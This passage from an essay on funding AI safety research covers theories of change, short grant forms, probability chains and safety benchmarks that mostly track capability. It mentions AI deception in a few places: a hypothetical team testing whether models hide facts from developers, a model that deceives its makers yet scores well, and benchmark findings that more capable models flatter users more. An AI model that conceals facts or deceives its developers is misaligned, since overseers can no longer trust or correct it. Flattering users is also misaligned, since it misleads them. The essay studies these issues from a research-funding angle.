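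That saves a lot of space, which is limited on application forms. Open Philanthropy's first stage allowed 300 words. AISI allows 500 words for the problem, 500 for deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget, while applicants using the Survival and Flourishing Fund's older form write one to three sentences. When Coefficient Giving (2026) invited proposals on global health and transformative AI, one reader asked how much of a theory of change had to fit into 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words. An applicant can state five causal steps and their assumptions at that length, but has little room for evidence for any of them.

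AISI received more than 800 applications in its first round, shortlisted 101 for full applications, and announced 60 grants. About seven in eight applications were therefore rejected on the short form alone. AISI gives shortlisted applicants a generous four weeks with a research sponsor to improve their proposals, but only after most of the selection has happened. A short first stage favours people whose goal the funder already accepts, because somebody with a new goal has to defend both the goal and the project in the same 500 words.

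Funders could correct for this by paying people to question the goals. Coefficient Giving's governance call invited research to improve "strategic clarity", which Muehlhauser said the field lacked. It suggested judging such research by whether any of the most likely results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. This is a good test, because a funder interested only in choosing goals has no reason to fund a study of AI timelines that would lead to the same grants whatever it found.

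After closing that call, Coefficient Giving decided to spend more staff time finding and filling critical gaps itself, and less on open calls for AI governance. It is likely to open more calls, but hasn't decided when. A funder that looks for gaps can fill one that nobody thought to apply for, but its own view of the goals will matter more. Because most organisations in the field depend on a few funders, a wrong choice of goal could misdirect a large share of the work.

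### Evidence for the goal and evidence for the project

Funders learn much more about whether a project is advancing its goal than about whether the goal was right. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to reduce existential risk, and in *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long Term Future Fund Grant Round* it expected a clear majority of its grants to concern risk from AI. According to a description of the fund in the grants directory Granted AI, organisations working on the long term have to rely on proxy measures, such as whether the public has become more supportive of their ideas, and have no robust way to know whether success on these measures will improve the long-term future. The description recommends that donors who want strong feedback give to global health instead.

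The Alignment Project's reporting rules don't address this difficulty. Researchers receive their money monthly after reporting on milestones, which AISI can easily check. But AISI's *How to apply* also requires a final report on the project's "overall impact". Researchers will write it when the project ends, when few developers will have had time to adopt a new method, let alone show that it made a model safer. An honest report would describe the outputs, list who has started to use them, and present any further impact as a forecast.

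Coefficient Giving's governance call starts new grantees with one or two years of funding, typically $200,000 to $2 million a year, and considers renewing the grant once there is evidence of success. In two years, the concealment team could find out whether its test works and whether a developer wants it, but it would learn almost nothing about whether undetected concealment is a likely route to catastrophe. Even if it isn't, a successful team would still have its grant renewed, probably for a larger amount.

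## How a project borrows an end state it has no path to

The concealment team can document only that its test works on some models and that a developer likes it. When the team asks for that larger grant, it may be tempted to write that its work is helping humanity reach existential security. That claim belongs to a theory of victory, and the team has no evidence for it.

People usually do this without meaning to mislead anyone. Application forms are short, and everyone involved already agrees that preventing a catastrophe matters, so it is easier to mention the end state than to show how the project would lead to it.

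### Five ways a claim slips

The simplest mistake is to cite the field's goal as if it were the project's own effect. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that people can't easily answer with a search engine. Its makers wrote that it "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments", meaning experiments on supervising AI systems whose work people can't check for themselves. They hoped these experiments would help experts get truthful answers from systems more capable than humans. Their wording was fair, because they claimed only to have made the experiments possible. But people can use the questions without doing any experiments on oversight. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) uses GPQA scores as part of its measure of what a model knows. A developer who reported a higher score as progress on oversight would be claiming a result that GPQA's makers only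 hoped the experiments would produce.

Counting outputs as outcomes is harder to notice, since researchers can point to something real. In *What is the theory of change behind writing papers about AI safety?*, Kajus (2025) asked whether researchers hoped their papers would reach decision-makers at AI companies, or politicians. Esben Kran first answered that adding to knowledge about making AI safe is good, and that papers suit a field with tens of thousands of professional researchers who could help. These reasons describe an output and some possible readers, and someone who took only the first would count every paper as progress. Kran then described who might act on the papers. He said that developers sometimes use them directly, but less often than people imagine, that journalists cite them as a source, and that politicians usually need somebody to bring them the findings.

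Many projects also depend on people using their work, but nobody has asked those people whether they would. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a method of scoring. One had put a benchmark on a website where developers share models and data, presented it at a conference, and still didn't know whether anyone was using it. Those who worked in industry said their own safety checks didn't use published benchmarks and instead relied on deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, logs of what users did, and complaints and other feedback.

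Five interviews can't show how common this is. Li and colleagues also found their interviewees through their own contacts and social media, and the benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health and bias, so developers may treat tests for catastrophic risks differently. Still, asking a likely user takes very little effort. One commenter on an exploratory research project noted that even if it went very well, somebody would have to read the write-up and act on it, and suggested finding the people who might do so and talking to them regularly.

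A long list of routes to impact can hide a weak step that they share. Most of Nanda's routes, for example, need tools that work on advanced models. Safety techniques can have the same problem. Many people in the field recommend "defence in depth", using several imperfect techniques so that one catches what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how far the techniques' failures overlap by comparing seven techniques against seven ways they could fail. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous model in ten for unrelated reasons, all three will miss only one in a thousand, but if they all miss the same models, the second and third add nothing.

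Finally, a project may help one theory of victory and harm another. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical research that AI policy needs, warns that mandatory registration of AI systems, or approval before sale, could keep small companies out and favour large ones if the rules are badly designed. Someone who wants a moratorium might welcome that, because inspectors would have fewer companies to watch. It would be a serious setback for anyone who hopes defensive acceleration will keep power spread among many actors. An applicant who says only that registration will reduce catastrophic risk is favouring one of these theories without telling the funder.

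### One chain in numbers

Suppose the concealment team estimates the chance of each step between its work and the end state, assuming the previous step has happened. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Chance, given the step before | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The test works on future models | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A leading developer adopts it | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| A result changes a decision | 0.3 | 0.036 |
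| That decision matters to the end state | 0.2 | 0.0072 |

No single step looks hopeless, but the chance that all four happen is about 1 in 139. If there is a 50% chance that somebody else would have done the work anyway, the chance that this team makes the difference falls to about 1 in 278. The team could truthfully write that a reliable test for concealment might help prevent a catastrophe, but a reader could easily take "might" to mean a much higher chance than that.

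A small chance isn't a reason to refuse the grant. Suppose a decision that matters lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With a 0.0036 chance of affecting such a decision, the grant lowers the chance of extinction by 0.000036, which saves 288,000 lives on average with eight billion people alive. If the grant costs $1 million, that is about $3.50 per life saved, while the best global health charities spend thousands of dollars. But a project a hundred times less likely to matter would still cost only about $350 per life, so a funder can't use the figure to choose between projects.

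The calculation is more useful for deciding what to do next. If six more months of work on the test raised the first chance from 0.3 to 0.35, the total would rise by a sixth. If the team spent a week talking to developers and one of them promised to run the test, the second chance might go from 0.4 to 0.8, and the total would double. If every developer refused, the team would find out before spending the money.

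### Nineteen routes through one step

An applicant with one weak chain may add more. Nanda counted 19 theories of impact for interpretability, so suppose a research project has 19 chains leading to lower risk, each with a 1 per cent chance of working. If the chains are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^19, or about 17 per cent, which would make the project a respectable bet.

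Now suppose every route first needs tools that work on the most advanced models, and there is a 5 per cent chance that anybody will build them. Each route still has a 1 per cent chance overall, so it has a 20 per cent chance once the tools exist. The chance that at least one of the 19 routes works is 0.05 × (1 − 0.8^19), or about 4.9 per cent, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 5 per cent.

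Ten routes would give about 4.5 per cent, so the last nine together add less than half a percentage point. Doubling the chance that somebody builds the tools would double the total. A researcher with a long list of routes should therefore look for what they have in common and work on that, or at least tell the funder about it.

Real lists fall between these cases, since some routes can work with cruder tools than others. But a reader can't tell from a list's length alone whether the figure is 17 per cent or 5 per cent.

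### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure one kind of borrowed claim. They define safetywashing as misrepresenting improvements in an AI system's general capabilities as improvements in safety. If larger models do better on a safety benchmark only because they do better at everything, a developer can train a larger model and announce progress on safety.

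They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the single combination of scores along which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capability score. Next they ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and calculated how closely that ranking agreed with the ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. They did the same with the computing power used to train each model, where they knew or could estimate it.

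For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. The 12 ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low. In the table, a higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models scored worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
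|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, intended for oversight research | 0.78 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round the model's rules | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
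| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely track general capability, and found that people couldn't reliably predict which ones by thinking about each benchmark's purpose. For example, two measures of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had correlations of 0.96 and 0.20 with accuracy.

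In the lower part of the table, more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help somebody build a weapon. A developer could therefore train a larger model and report better scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA while the danger from misuse went up.

A property that correlates highly with capabilities can still be important. A truthful model is safer in some ways than one that repeats myths, even if it became truthful by getting larger. The correlation shows only that developers will probably improve the property anyway, so a safety grant adds less. Researchers can also use a capability-linked benchmark properly by testing a new technique while holding the model fixed. Ren and colleagues accept this but say that norms like holding the model fixed are weak, and that researchers drop them when a benchmark becomes popular.

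They go too far in calling alignment theory, which reasons from large risks down to research problems, a counterproductive guide for machine-learning research. Their evidence shows that a few benchmarks fail to isolate what the theorists worry about, but it doesn't test whether the worry is correct. A model that deceives its makers could do very well on MT-Bench, so a theorist might reasonably reply that somebody should build a better benchmark.

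Later work supports the main finding but complicates it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Some of the benchmarks may be bad, or "bias" and "refusal" may each cover several things. Either way, a developer who reports one score has not shown that a model is safe in general.

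BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how this can go wrong. In one version, the text doesn't give enough information to answer the question, so a model that picks the stereotype reveals a bias. In the second version, the text contains the answer, and a model can do well just by reading carefully. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the first version had a correlation of −0.37 with capability, and scores on the second had a correlation of 0.77. They criticised Google DeepMind for reporting the second as a safety result. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. They also found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result companies published with a new commercial model.

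Wang and colleagues looked at benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure and beat five of the 21 real models. The correlation between R-Judge and one test of general knowledge was 0.71 when the score covered both kinds of record, but only 0.16 when it covered how often a model recognised the safe ones. Whether R-Judge just measures capability may therefore depend on how it is scored.

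Small samples can also mislead. Across seven models, R-Judge scores and refusal of harmful tasks had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. *Safetywashing* uses a larger sample of 26 chat models, but they all date from 2024 or earlier, so its exact figures may not hold for today's systems.

Some evidence suggests that safety work can make agents safer in ways that scale doesn't. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than would be expected from general improvements. But *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that telling agents to be safe reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10 per cent. Several of the benchmarks it covers also showed early signs that more capable models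 were easier to attack or more likely to misbehave.

A good score on a safety benchmark doesn't establish that a model does less harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent covered only risks that people had already identified. Most reported a simple pass rate and ignored how bad each failure would be. The paper suggests multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often users make it. By its figures, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of requests for sexual content. Users ask for sexual content more than a hundred times as often, so out of every million user requests, the model would fail to refuse about 11 concerning self-harm and about 9,000 for sexual content. These numbers don't measure how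 much harm each answer does, and one answer about self-harm could matter more than thousands with sexual content.

Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why safetywashing happens. People assume work is about safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher did it. Companies want to look responsible, especially when regulators are watching. Researchers describe ordinary capability work as safety work to get grants. Funders can help prevent this by asking applicants whether a larger model would solve the problem without their work.

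### Research several steps from a decision

In 2025 a campaigner from a ten-person lobbying group in Washington made a related complaint about policy research, arguing that most research on AI governance was three or four steps away from what would actually change AI companies' incentives. By the campaigner's count, passing a law is zero steps away, persuading politicians to pass it is one, drafting it is two, commenting on somebody else's draft is three, and general theory about AI policy is four or more.

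The campaigner counted about 200 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or between three and four researchers for every advocate. Work that supports advocates is more valuable when there are more of them. A paper that makes every advocate 1 per cent more effective adds the equivalent of ten advocates if there are 1,000, but only about half an advocate if there are 56. In the second case, the researcher could have achieved more by becoming an advocate.

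The campaigner also had direct evidence that politicians lacked basic facts more than theory, and supplying those facts doesn't require a new paper. In late 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover people who work for AI developers.

The campaigner had an interest in the conclusion, because most of the field's large donors had turned the group down. The count also relied on quick judgements from websites and job titles. A more basic problem is that the number of steps doesn't determine the chance of success. Four steps with an 80 per cent chance each have a 41 per cent chance of all succeeding, which is better than one step with a 30 per cent chance. Lobbying for a law that Congress is very unlikely to pass could be a worse bet than writing a paper that a regulator has asked for.

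The argument also assumes that researchers already know which laws would help. For the campaigner, the value of governance work is roughly the quality of the ideas times the power of the advocacy, so excellent ideas with no advocates achieve nothing. But if an idea is harmful, its quality is negative, and stronger advocacy makes things worse. The campaigner was very confident that the best policies would do more good than harm, but Muehlhauser had found little agreement on which goals would. *Position* makes a similar case for research, arguing that badly designed rules could burden AI research without making products safe.

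The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because *Position* asks for research aimed at making particular proposals work, and the campaigner's scale puts that kind of research only two or three steps from a law. Both would have doubts about a paper that catalogues considerations and recommends further research. The campaigner proposes a quick test for everyone else. Someone who has spent four weeks on a paper should spend another eight hours trying to get it to someone with the authority to act on it. If they can't think of anyone to send it to, that suggests a gap in their theory of change.

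### Hidden failure

A project can find willing users and still do no good, which Brinkman calls "hidden failure" in *Why even experts don't know what to do about AI risk*. Brinkman treats impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness. A team soon notices if nobody adopts its work, but it may never discover that the work doesn't reduce risk. It could have users, citations, funding and admiring friends and still be making things worse. A business is more likely to find out, because customers stop paying for a product that doesn't do what they want.

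Some experienced people worry about this in their own work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has said that the chance of doing good may be barely above 50 per cent for work on the scale AI safety people hope for. Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 for reasons Brinkman describes as similar.

The concealment team's 0.0036 was the chance that its work would matter, whether by helping or by doing harm. A reliable test could, for instance, reassure a government that would otherwise have stopped a dangerous project. If the work does matter, and has a 51 per cent chance of helping and a 49 per cent chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is 2 per cent of what it would be if it were certain to help. That reduces 0.0036 to 0.000072, about 1 in 14,000.

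The claim that projects fail without anyone noticing is hard to prove or refute, because nobody can count the failures if nobody can see whether a project reduces risk. Brinkman answers that rough predictions still help, because experienced people can often give specific reasons why a project is unlikely to work. This is a reasonable answer for clear failures, such as a technique that training would quickly defeat, but it helps less with projects that experienced people disagree about.

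### The case against demanding a full chain

If funders required every applicant to set out the whole chain with a probability for each step, they would reward people for making up numbers. If each of the concealment team's four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be anywhere from 0.00045 to 0.115, a 256-fold range. Two honest teams with the same project might submit figures at opposite ends of that range. A funder who ranked applications by the product would mostly be ranking them by optimism, and a candid applicant who wrote "we don't know" would come last.

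The demand for such estimates is especially hard on basic research. A theorist in agent foundations can't estimate the chance that a developer will adopt a definition nobody has found yet. Defenders of curiosity-driven research have a strong argument here against backchaining, because the theorist would have to invent both the user and the probability, and people who are good at that aren't necessarily good at theory.

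Defenders can also say that no single project needs a full chain. If a funder supports 100 independent projects and each has a 1 per cent chance of an important success, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent, even though each project would look likely to fail beforehand. A portfolio can also divide the chain, with one team building a test, another persuading developers to use it and a third drafting the rule that requires it.

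This is the best argument against the strict view, but it moves the responsibility to the funder. Suppose a funder can pay for six projects and chooses six teams, each with an independent 0.3 chance of building a working test. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^6, or about 0.88. With the later steps unchanged, the portfolio has a 0.88 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 2.1 per cent, chance of mattering. If the funder instead pays for three such teams and three groups that work on adoption, and those groups raise the chance of adoption from 0.4 to 0.7, the chance of a working test falls to about 0.66, but the portfolio's chance of mattering rises to about 2.8 per cent.

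The funder can make that choice only by thinking about the whole chain. The six teams may all correctly say that adoption is somebody else's job, and nobody may be doing it. Portfolios, like long lists of routes, are also vulnerable to shared failures. If a hundred projects depend on one AI company's goodwill, they could all fail together if the company withdraws it.

### A modest rule

Both sides might accept a less demanding rule, that a project should claim only what its own kind of account supports and name the link it does not cover. A plan, for example, supports claims about tasks, not about lower risk. The concealment team could write: "Our test finds 80 per cent of the facts we trained models to hide. One developer has agreed to try it. We aren't working on what a developer should do when a model fails, and we don't know of anyone who is."

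This allows projects with no path to any end state, as long as the applicants admit it, and people who want a full chain will object to that. But the funder can now see the gap and reject the project because of it. If eight in ten applicants name the same missing link, the funder also learns where the next grant should go, which it couldn't learn from ten applications that all mention existential security.

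The stronger objection is that people ignore caveats. The paper introducing Winogender, a benchmark for gender bias, warned that the benchmark can't prove a model is free of bias, and the BBQ paper presented the version that contains the answers as a comparison for the version that doesn't. Ren and colleagues found that such warnings did little to stop developers from using benchmarks to claim progress on safety. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed even documented their own blind spots. The rule therefore has to apply to people who repeat a claim as well as to those who first make it. A company that publishes a safety score could follow Wang and colleagues' advice and state what the score measures, how it calculated the score and which models it tested.

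Defenders of basic research should find the rule easier to accept because it doesn't require probabilities. Without inventing a user, a theorist could write in one sentence that nobody yet knows how to express the definitions in terms of a neural network, and that this work can't start until the definitions exist. But a candid applicant may still lose to one who leaves the gap out. Funders could prevent this by asking every applicant, "Which step between your results and lower risk will you not be working on, and who is?" The answer would fit even on a 300-word form.

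The rule doesn't catch a project with a complete path to an end state that other people think is a disaster. An applicant who wants one country to win the race to advanced AI might name every link in the path. Such an applicant should also say which theory of victory the work would set back. Applicants are poor judges of the harm their own work might do, so a funder could ask somebody who favours the rival theory to review the application.
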